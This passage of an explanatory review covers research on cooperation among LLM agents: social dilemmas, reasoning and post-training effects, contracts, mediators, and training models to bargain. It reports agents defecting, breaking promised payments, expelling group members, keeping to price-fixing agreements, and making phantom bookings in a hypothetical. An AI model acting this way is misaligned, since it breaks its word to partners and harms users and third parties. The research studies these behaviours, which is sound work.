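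*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that reasoning pushes models towards choices that are rational for the individual and bad for the group. In its 15-round public goods game, seven agents each received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute, and they could join a group whose members reward and punish each other. The prompt didn't give them a goal. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, but the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4.

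Their own results for o3-mini complicate this, because it contributed more when it reasoned more. Its average contribution was 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The figure for the high setting comes from a single run, in which the agents earned about 37 tokens per round, apparently because they punished each other too much. They would have had 40 if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

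In *The Memory Curse*, removing written reasoning often reduced the loss of cooperation. The effect was largest for Llama 3.3 70B in the trust game with 80 visible rounds, where the model cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 7% with it. In the other three games, however, the model always cooperated even with reasoning.

The broadest comparison found no clear effect of reasoning on how selfishly models play. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open models on six games, scoring play from 0 for the group's best outcome to 1 for the selfish equilibrium. Models with a thinking mode scored 0.02 higher on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.11. Asking models to reason step by step made practically no difference.

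These averages rule out a general collapse like the one from GPT-4o to o1, but a smaller effect is still possible. One of the six games rewards everyone for making the same high effort, so a selfish agent has no reason to hold back if it trusts the others to do the same. Averaging over such different games could hide harm in the social dilemmas.

These studies suggest that reasoning can make some models much more selfish in some games. But it can help when selfishness isn't the problem, as it did for GPT-5.4 mini in the traffic game. The simplest way to find out which effect reasoning has is to run the same model with reasoning on and off.

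### What post-training changes

Post-training could also shape how agents react to their partners. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) followed up on the memory curse by comparing seven families of small open models at three stages: before any post-training, after training on examples of good answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds and could see either the last 2 or the last 40.

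The first row of the table averages six games. The donation game is a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. All the cooperation rates are for 40 visible rounds.

| | Base | After examples | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from seeing 40 rounds instead of 2 (percentage points) | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |
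| Public goods, contributing costs least | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Public goods, contributing costs most | 57% | 34% | 31% |
| Donation game, giving helps others most | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Donation game, giving helps others least | 54% | 13% | 9% |

The extra sensitivity to history appears mostly after training on examples. The further change in the last stage may be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues conclude that post-training amplifies the memory curse. That is true on average, but base models aren't necessarily better partners. In the donation game, they cooperated about 54% of the time, close to chance, whether giving helped the others a lot or hardly at all. Post-training may have taught the models to respond to payoffs and past behaviour, and in a social dilemma an agent that responds to its own payoffs will often defect. Base models didn't choose at random in every game, though. In a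 game where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, they volunteered less when doing so meant giving up more of their payoff.

Later training can raise cooperation again. In one model family studied across seven training stages, a round of reinforcement learning for following instructions increased cooperation in both single and repeated games. Seeing a longer history still reduced the resulting model's cooperation more than it reduced the base version's.

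Single-round tests can miss such changes. When the volunteer game had one round, models in the last stage volunteered about 3 percentage points more than those trained only on examples, but in repeated play they volunteered 7 points less.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a similar divide between single and repeated games in how well models predict people. It compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 choices that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiations and repeated games, using the probability that each model assigned to the available options. Base models predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But in single-round games, post-trained models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons, and they were also ahead in the first round of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, before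 the players had any history.

Shapira and colleagues argue that people rate fair and reasonable answers highly during post-training, so models learn how people ought to behave and underestimate the retaliation and bluffing that develop over several rounds. But post-trained models' predictions for single-round games were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, so the models may have learned textbook game theory as well as how people ought to behave.

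None of the models in this study played the games themselves. An agent that misjudges how a partner will react to a tough offer might well bargain badly, but showing this would need a separate test.

### Training in a world that doesn't react

In the position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of agents' failures in what training leaves out. The paper reports no experiments. It starts by observing that developers train models on fixed collections of text and against fixed reward models, then test them on fixed benchmarks, none of which changes in response to what the model does.

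According to Trivedi and colleagues, this approach assumes that the world works independently of what the model does and will stay the same after the model is released. It also treats other agents as part of the environment that the model must predict.

In the usual mathematical description of a single learner, an action *a* in state *s* leads to a new state *s′* with probability

*P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

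This probability doesn't depend on the learner's policy *π*, its overall way of choosing actions. But if others notice the policy and adapt to it, the probability becomes

*P<sub>π</sub>*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

and what the learner knew about *P* may no longer be true. Trivedi and colleagues imagine booking agents that learn to make phantom reservations so that their users always get a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in restaurants that are officially full. The authors call such strategies self-undermining, because the harder an agent exploits a pattern, the faster others change it.

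Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly capable model could not reliably predict these reactions, because large-scale use of a new system creates situations that have never occurred before, people change their behaviour when they know that someone is predicting it, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to work through. They add that even a system with perfect predictions would have no right to settle matters in which other people should have a say.

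Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition weeds out uncooperative agents when partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish cheating. But agents often deal with strangers or through intermediaries, and a company can retrain or rename an agent that has a bad reputation.

The argument fits the traffic game well, where agents crowded onto one road because each expected the others to avoid it. It explains less well why models differ, since all the models Affonso tested probably went through training of this general kind, yet some cooperated far more than others. It also fits o3's failure poorly, because sending free information is the right policy no matter how the other agents adapt. The best test of the argument would be to train otherwise identical models, some with partners that adapt and others with partners that don't.

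### Do abler models cooperate less?

The title of Yadav and colleagues' paper raises this possibility, but their results don't show a trend in either direction. Across the eight models, the correlation between general ability and score was 0.16. With so few models, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would have been statistically significant. The striking comparison, between o3 and the smaller o3-mini, involves only one pair of models.

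"Abler" can mean larger, newer or better at reasoning, and these have different effects:

| | Less cooperation | More cooperation, or no clear change |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | o3 completed fewer tasks than o3-mini | Larger open models played slightly closer to the group's best outcome |
| More reasoning | o1 cooperated far less than GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed little, and 41 open models showed no clear effect |
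| Newer | OpenAI's small models became less cooperative | Google's Flash models became more cooperative |

The best evidence on model size comes from Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, who also took reasoning and mathematical ability into account. On their scale from 0 to 1, a model ten times as large scored about 0.06 closer to the group's best outcome, a small improvement. Their largest model had only 70 billion parameters.

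Affonso's results support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Mini (6.3%) and GPT-5 Nano (1.5%). Affonso attributes the difference to model size, but GPT-5.4 is also newer than the other two. Its result at least shows that the decline in cooperation among OpenAI's models wasn't permanent.

Reasoning made little difference to how often Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in Affonso's data. The ordinary version cooperated 28.5% of the time and the thinking version 26.5%, a far smaller drop than Li and Shirado found with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Which company developed a model mattered more in Affonso's data than the model's size, reasoning or generation. This could reflect different choices in post-training, although companies also differ in their data and methods in ways that outsiders can't see.

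Some newer models cooperate better in tests closer to real work. Almost all of Claude Mythos 5's conflicts over a shared program ended in a truce, and several recent large models kept promises to each other when sharing a computer. These results are evidence against a general rule that models become less cooperative as they advance.

The setup can also matter more than any of these factors. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemma but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's mostly repeated games. Even the size of the payoffs can change how often models cooperate. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested models at ten payoff scales, multiplying every payoff by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, so a consistent player should cooperate equally often at every scale.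 But Grok 4.20's cooperation rate in English varied by 86 percentage points across the scales, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate in Arabic varied by 8.

In the paper's main analysis of five models, the choice of model accounted for 45% of the variation in average cooperation, and the payoff scale accounted for only 6%. Another 18% came from models reacting differently to the same change of scale, so a ranking of models at one scale may not hold at another.

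A tester can isolate the effect of model size by testing a smaller and a larger model from the same release at several payoff scales. The effect of release date is much harder to isolate, because a new version usually changes the data, the post-training and the reasoning together. However, someone deciding whether to upgrade an agent doesn't need to separate these causes.

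## What instructions, talk and contracts can fix without training

The simplest remedy for overfishing in GovSim is to tell the agents, in one sentence, that there will be fewer fish next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" The simulation calculates the amount and updates it as the stock changes.

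The effect varied widely between models when Curvo and colleagues repeated the experiment, with three runs per model:

| | Months survived without hint | Months survived with hint | Catch per agent with hint (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | 89 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 12 | 74 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 12 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 7.7 | 61 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 | 51 |
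| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The hint may work by giving agents the answer, and GPT-4o's results support this objection. With the hint, its agents' catch rose from 71 tons each to 116. A target number would explain that rise, since an appeal to restraint shouldn't make cautious agents fish more. GPT-4o-mini's agents caught exactly 120 tons each, or 10 tons a month. A tester could separate the effect of the number from that of the appeal by asking agents what would happen if everyone did the same, without stating an amount.

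The hint also works only if somebody knows the limit and if equal shares make sense. On the computing cluster, equal shares would leave most of Nadia's test runs unfinished.

Telling agents that they like or trust each other is just as easy but less reliable. Shen and colleagues, who found mixed effects in GovSim, also had groups of agents debate factual questions. Groups with only positive relations usually gave fewer correct majority answers than groups told nothing about relations. Some of these groups agreed more often and were wrong more often when they agreed.

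### One word before acting

Letting agents talk takes a little more work, because someone has to provide a channel and the agents have to read it. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested a very small amount of talk in a four-player stag hunt. If all four agents hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the hare hunters get 3 each and the stag hunters get nothing.

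In a stag hunt game, four different models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, never hunted the stag when they couldn't talk. When each could broadcast one word before choosing, they hunted it 48.3% of the time. GPT-4o and o1-preview went from 0% to 100% coordination.

Talk suits this game because nobody gains by lying. A hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it has no reason to lure them into hunting the stag.

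A rate of 48.3% doesn't establish that talking earned the agents more points, though. If the agents matched each other's choices in every round, they would average 6.4 points per round at that rate. If they chose independently, all four would hunt the stag in only about 5% of rounds, and they would average 2.1 points, less than they would get by always hunting hares.

The results for groups of two pairs from the same model family are harder to interpret. Talk barely changed how often agents hunted the stag (52.2% without it, 50.0% with it), yet Madmoun and Lahlou report that the average payoff rose from 17.9 points to exactly 30. In a three-round game, an agent can get 30 points only if everyone hunts the stag every time, which is inconsistent with the reported 50% rate.

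In a social dilemma, an agent can promise to cooperate and still gain by defecting. Madmoun and Lahlou tested communication in a ten-round public goods game in which four agents each received 20 tokens per round. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6, and agents could then spend one token to take three from another agent. One-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184 tokens to 128. Both payoffs were below the 200 tokens each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

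Punishment seems to have caused the loss, because at a contribution rate of 71% each agent would have had about 285 tokens if nobody had been punished. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

With a multiplier of 4, talk raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 458 to 480. But in this version an agent gets back the full value of every token it contributes, so it loses nothing by keeping its word, and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

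Talking helps agents limit their use in GovSim, where they see each other's catches and meet again the next month. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions from groups of the four better models, overuse rose by 22%. Talking helps only if agents read their messages before they act, which is why blocking payment until they had read them helped with group orders.

### Practice games that taught pessimism

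Madmoun and Lahlou also tried to prepare agents for the public goods game with practice games. The agents played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, then a four-player version, and then a short public goods game without punishment. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the logs and wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the agents' prompts for the next game. The models' weights did not change.

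The briefing made them worse:

| Preparation | Average payoff (tokens) |
|---|---|
| None | 212 |
| Short public goods game only | 199 |
| All three games in random order | 182 |
| All three games in order | 154 |
| All three games in order, with neutral lessons | 251 |

Agents given neutral lessons, such as "Consider your options carefully", played the same games and did better than agents with no preparation, so the content of the strategic lessons must have caused most of the harm. Defecting is the selfish choice in a three-round prisoner's dilemma, and the strategic lessons encouraged the same choice in a longer game where cooperation could be worthwhile. One DeepSeek agent cited the lessons when it decided on "preemptive defection from Round 1". Madmoun and Lahlou found this kind of pessimism in 62% of the reasoning they examined from agents with strategic lessons, and in less than 5%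 from agents with neutral ones.

The experiment did not include a sequence that starts with games in which cooperation works, so the result doesn't show that practice always hurts, but it is a warning for anyone whose agents write notes to themselves after each task. If an agent becomes less cooperative over time, a tester can delete the notes and run the task again, which is much easier than undoing a lesson stored in a model's weights would be.

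### Four ways to change the rules

A selfish agent may ignore a hint and break a promise. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four changes to the rules that can make cooperation the selfish choice:

- **Repetition:** the same agents play again and remember what happened.
- **Reputation:** agents change partners each round but see a record of the new partner's past behaviour.
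- **Mediation:** agents may let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone can read in advance.
- **Contracts:** agents agree on payments to each other that depend on what they do.

Contracts are the easiest to show in numbers. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, an agent gains 1 point by defecting, whatever its partner does. Suppose the two agents sign a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2 points. The first number is agent A's payoff:

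| | No contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 3 | 2, 1 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The contract only moves existing points from a defector to the agent it harmed. With the contract in place, an agent gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does. Any transfer above 1 point would make cooperation the better choice.

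A mediator can achieve much the same without payments. It might cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse for an agent than defecting on its own, and it is better if the other agent delegates too.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played against each other and themselves in four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. The scores run from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most:

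| | Average score | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the rules | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any intervention, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. Given their instructions, defecting was the right choice in a one-off game.

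Agents cooperated much less when partners changed than when they met the same partners again. When reputation records were available, the models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. Seeing more of the record reduced cooperation further. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, an article about the project, Tewolde suggests that agents can see plainly from a contract what they stand to gain, whereas they have to interpret a record and had no shared standard for judging it.

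In theory, all four changes can sustain cooperation between selfish agents, so the gaps between their results show how well these models used each one. The gaps may also depend on design details, and Tewolde cautions that other designs could produce a different ranking. For mediation and contracts, for example, each agent proposed a version and the group voted on which to use, so the group often needed only one agent with a good idea.

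The average score can also be high when the split is unequal. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Claude's score is very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also observed that Claude was sometimes too nice. Its score rose to 0.80 in the simulation, as models that sometimes defected lost users.

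In the simulation, users can only choose among the same six models, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained a new model to find loopholes in contracts.

### Telling agents how alike they are

Two agents that tend to make the same choices have another reason to cooperate. Suppose both would normally defect in the game above, and A is thinking of cooperating. If B reasons the same way with probability *b*, A can expect 2*b* points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating looks better when *b* is above 1/2.

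Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because A's choice doesn't cause B's, but many models act as if it is. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the similarity score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%.

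GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80%, in 70% of trials, then cooperated less as the score rose further, and always defected at 100%. GPT-4o chose roughly at random.

This remedy needs no payments or mediator, but it depends on a meaningful score, and the models were poor at judging whether a score was meaningful. When Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still responded to it. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores but cooperated in some trials when the random score was 100%. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

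The researchers then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models recovered a little over 70% of the possible gain from cooperation, about as much as with mediation in *CoopEval*. With scores based on a very difficult knowledge test, on which their answers often differed, they recovered almost nothing. But when the models read each other's answers and explanations on that same test and judged their similarity themselves, they saw themselves as similar despite the different answers and recovered 62%.

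A selfish agent could report a false similarity score and then defect, so Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that nobody can verify. Similarity also doesn't help agents that have to make different choices, such as copies that need to take different roads to avoid crowding.

### Contracts and laws that agents write themselves

The contracts in *CoopEval* cover a single choice between a few options. Agents doing real work would have to agree on longer plans and decide which parts to put in writing. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a board game for two agents.

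The agents cross a board of red and blue squares, and each step costs a chip of the same colour. One agent's chips are almost all red and the other's almost all blue, so on many boards they need each other's help. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. An agent can promise to pay for some of its partner's steps and then break the promise. Across six models, agents failed to deliver 32% of the promised payments. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

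Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game. The first two set out who would pay for which squares. In the first, a judge model turned the agreement into a list of squares and payers, both agents confirmed it, and software made the payments. In the second, the agreement remained a conversation, and the judge reread it at every step to decide whether it covered the move. In the third, an agent could promise its partner up to 20 of its own points if it reached the goal.

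The coded contracts for squares raised the agents' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither agent could reach the goal alone, the two kinds of contract for squares had opposite effects:

| | Both agents reach the goal |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |
| Contract in code | 79% |

Contracts in ordinary language and contracts in code both covered about 1.3 squares per agent, but each agent needed help with two, so the agents still had to make some deals during the game. Agents with an ordinary-language contract made only half as many of these deals as agents with a code contract. They often refused further trades, saying the contract already covered what they needed. A vague agreement can therefore be worse than none if it stops agents from checking what is missing.

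The coded contracts for squares mostly helped the weaker side. On boards where only one agent needed help, the dependent agent's score rose by 68%, while the other agent had no significant gain. This is fairer, but it gives the stronger agent little reason to sign. It could have asked for something in return, but the models seldom found a deal that left both sides better off. The contracts over points let the weaker agent offer points in return for help, but they were often one-sided. On 39% of these boards, only one agent stood to receive any points from the other. Each model negotiated only with a copy of itself, and most played each board once.

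Agents can also write rules for a whole group. In Rehm's fishing experiments, they wrote laws as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal on a copy of the game, the agents voted, and the software enforced whatever passed. The laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, although a run counted as a success if nobody starved, even if the group expelled someone. When the lake could barely feed everyone, laws did not raise the success rate.

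The agents could write the laws they needed but often didn't pass them. Catch limits made up 47% of proposals, and 35% of those passed. Proposals to expel a member named in the preview made up 17%, and fewer than 2% of those passed. In a separate test, Rehm had agents vote on one fixed law many times. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the member to be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later round and the preview showed no effects. Letting voters read the whole program didn't close this gap.

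When the lake could not feed all five agents, a shared starting reserve of 100 tons raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all their members. Letting agents reason at length raised the rate by the same amount, but all eleven groups that succeeded this way had removed at least one member. A tester should therefore check how a group survived before copying its rules.

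### Who would enforce the agreement?

In all these experiments, the software that ran the game also enforced the rules. It tracked every move and controlled every point, and agents could not bribe or ignore it. Agents on the open internet have no such system to enforce the rules. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and stop agents at will, so an agent's bad reputation may not last long.

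Enforcement is easiest when the agents meet on a platform that controls what they want. Suppose Rosa's agent agrees to pause its job tonight in exchange for some of Nadia's tokens on Friday. The cluster's scheduler could hold both users to the deal because it hands out the tokens. Similarly, a marketplace could take a deposit from each side before a deal and, if one side breaks the deal, give that side's deposit to the other.

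Some promises are harder to check. Software can check whether a job has stopped, but not whether an agent made a reasonable effort to find Rosa another time slot. Somebody would have to judge that, and a judge model could make mistakes or be misled by a persuasive agent. If the agents work for different companies, the companies may need an ordinary legal contract that says who pays when an agent breaks a promise. Users also have to decide how much their agents may promise, because a binding contract would commit them to a bad bargain as well as a good one.

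Payments are not always possible either. Tewolde and colleagues note that people can't always transfer what they value, for example when they are emotionally attached to an item. A hospital could hardly let an agent buy an earlier appointment from a sicker patient. In such cases, a mediator with a published rule is more suitable, provided everyone trusts whoever runs it.

Whoever enforces contracts must also be willing to refuse some. The payment that stops an agent from defecting in a prisoner's dilemma would also stop a seller from leaving a price cartel. GPT-5.6 Sol could undercut its two rivals by a cent because only its promise bound it to their agreed minimum price. An enforceable penalty would have prevented even that small price cut. Before enforcing a contract, a platform should therefore work out how much it would harm people who didn't sign it.

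## Training a model to bargain

Instructions and contracts leave the model unchanged. In 2026, several teams instead trained models to bargain, hoping to stop them from agreeing too quickly, revealing their limits or accepting losses. Most used similar methods.

### The usual recipe

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes the recipe in detail. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, to haggle over products listed on Craigslist and Amazon:

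1. They separated offers from talk. Agents could chat freely, but only formal commands to make, accept or reject an offer were binding. A program could then calculate each side's profit without guessing whether "I might manage 50" was an offer.
2. They gave the models examples to imitate, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 negotiated with a copy of itself, and the researchers filtered the transcripts and cut them into single turns. Qwen learned to produce each turn from everything that came before it.
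3. They used reinforcement learning. Qwen negotiated with GPT-4.1, as buyer or seller, and a program calculated its reward.

GPT-4.1 did not learn during this process. A fixed partner keeps the task stable and avoids the risk that two models learning together develop habits that work only with each other. But the trained model may learn to exploit that particular partner's weaknesses.

Examples to imitate matter because a model can't earn a reward for something it never tries. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning alone didn't improve a 4B model's haggling over Craigslist items, because as a buyer it almost never opened below its own target price. The model improved when it imitated examples first.

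### Comparing negotiations within a group

A profit of 5 is excellent if the surplus is 6 and poor if it is 50. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the most common reinforcement learning method in these studies, allows for this by running the same negotiation several times and comparing the results. If negotiation *g* earns a reward of *R<sub>g</sub>*, its advantage is

*A<sub>g</sub>* = (*R<sub>g</sub>* − *R̄*) / *σ*

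where *R̄* is the group's average reward and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around that average. In practice, researchers add a tiny constant to *σ* to avoid dividing by zero.

Take a buyer who values an item at 60 and a seller whose cost is 40. The model in training is the buyer, and its reward is its share of the surplus of 20. Suppose four attempts end like this:

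| Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at 48 | 0.6 | +1.34 |
| Deal at 52 | 0.4 | +0.45 |
| Deal at 56 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| No deal | 0 | −1.34 |

The average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.22. Training makes what the model wrote in the first two negotiations more likely and what it wrote in the last two less likely. The deal at 56 gained the buyer 4, but its advantage is still negative because its reward is below the group's average. If all four negotiations had ended at 52, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

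GRPO gives every word in a negotiation the same advantage, so a friendly greeting gets as much credit as a clever opening offer. The model needs to train on many groups of negotiations to tell their effects apart. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point.

### Holding out or closing the deal

In the bilateral trade study, imitation and reinforcement learning had opposite effects. The table shows some of the results for negotiations with a surplus. The share is calculated only from negotiations that ended in a deal.

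| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share, against GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer's share, against o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| 14B seller's deal rate, against GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller's deal rate, against o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

The models learned by imitation to hold out for better terms. The skill carried over to bargaining against o3-mini, which wasn't part of the training, and to cheap items, where there is little room to haggle. In the cheapest fifth of cases, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%.

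However, holding out left both the 14B seller's user and the buyers worse off, even though the seller took a larger share of the surplus per deal. Before training, the seller reached a deal in 97.3% of negotiations and took 39.4% of the surplus in those deals, or about 38% of the total available. After imitation, it reached a deal in only 49.3% of negotiations. Sellers' shares per deal then ranged from 51% to 68% across models, partners and price levels, so even at 68%, this seller would have received only about 34% of the total.

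The researchers attribute the results of reinforcement learning to the reward, which included up to 1.5 points for valid commands and consistent offers, plus the agent's share of the surplus. Any profitable deal earned a share and walking away earned none, so training favoured closing deals. This explanation fits the 14B seller but can't fully account for the 8B buyer, whose share halved while its reported deal rate against GPT-4.1 stayed at 69.8%. The buyer's average share of the available surplus therefore fell, although the reward was supposed to increase it.

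The reward was also the same for a sensible refusal as for a deal at a loss, since both counted as a share of zero. When there was no surplus to divide, the 8B seller still made a deal with o3-mini 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

### One seller and several buyers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a 30B Qwen3 model to sell one item to one of three buyers with different secret budgets. The seller can send only seven messages in total, and no buyer sees the others' conversations. The reward for a sale is the seller's profit divided by the gap between its cost and the list price, up to a maximum of 1. The reward is 0 for no sale and −1 for naming a price below cost or breaking the format.

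The buyers were frozen copies of a model that had already learned to bargain. They came from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trained a 30B agent for one-on-one negotiations. That agent achieved more than twice the reward and surplus that GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did with reasoning turned on.

The seller learned in three phases. In the first 12 training steps, it nearly stopped selling below cost. By step 30, it was closing more deals, though at barely more than cost. From then on it raised its prices and got better at finding the buyer with the largest budget. Liu and colleagues then tested it on products it hadn't seen:

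| | Trained seller | Same model, untrained | GPT-5.1, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three buyers: average reward | 0.58 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Three buyers: deal rate | 82.8% | 35.5% | 68.0% |
| Three buyers: deals that went to the richest buyer | 99.5% | 57.1% | 38.2% |
| Five buyers: average reward | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Five buyers: deal rate | 70.7% | 73.7% | 95.1% |
| Five buyers: deals that went to the richest buyer | 70.7% | 56.4% | 46.5% |

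Liu and colleagues attribute the 99.5% to messages that probe each buyer's budget, but a simpler strategy might do almost as well. In the three-buyer game, one buyer can always pay at least the list price, while the other two can pay at most 80% of it. A seller that keeps its price close to the list price will therefore sell to the right buyer or not at all. In a sample transcript, the trained seller starts by asking each buyer for the full list price.

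The test with five buyers removed this pattern, and the trained seller chose the richest buyer less reliably. It still earned the highest reward because it kept 77% of the gap between cost and list price on each deal, compared with 42% for GPT-5.1. But it closed fewer deals. GPT-5.1 never sold below cost, so its deal rate suggests at least 95% of these markets had a profitable deal, and the trained seller missed about a quarter of those deals. The "diverse" buyers came from three stages of a single training run, so the test is weak evidence of how the seller would do against other companies' models.

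### Does size matter?

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model to negotiate as sellers. In training, the sellers negotiated with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini over contracts with 7 to 10 terms, which leaves room for trades that benefit both sides. The reward was based on the seller's own result, from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and was −0.3 if there was no deal. Format errors and long negotiations reduced the reward slightly.

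Each seller then took part in 1,152 negotiations with two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers tried two learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. The table shows average scores:

| | Untrained | Lower rate, 104 steps | Tripled rate, 56 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5B | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12B | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
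| 31B | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

The larger models gained much more at the lower rate, but tripling the rate gave the 4.5B model the largest gain of all, about 0.09. The lower-rate results alone are therefore weak evidence that small models can't learn to bargain. After training at the higher rate, the 4.5B model did roughly as well as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did as sellers (0.515 and 0.504). The 12B model beat both after training, but it had already matched them before training. The researchers trained each model only once at each rate, so a second run might change the pattern.

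The gains didn't always transfer. On used-car sales, a subject not used in training, only two of eight gains were clearly above zero. A 2.3B seller trained at ten times the lower rate gained 0.11 against GPT-5.6 Terra and nothing against Claude Sonnet 5, apparently because it had learned what works on GPT models. When it failed to reach a deal, it had often repeated the same refusal in all twelve of its turns. Its overall score still rose by 0.05, so a tester looking only at the average would have considered the training a success.

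### Firmer language, and some invented facts

SocialRL, Hua and colleagues' method, covers a wider range of tasks. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3 4B for each of six tasks, using a method called PPO. Instead of comparing negotiations within a group, PPO trains a second model to predict the reward and compares the actual result with that prediction. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, for the trained agent's side of the negotiation:

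| Task | Before | After | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal (dividing items) | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Craigslist (price) | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Job offer (five terms) | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Calendar (meeting time) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
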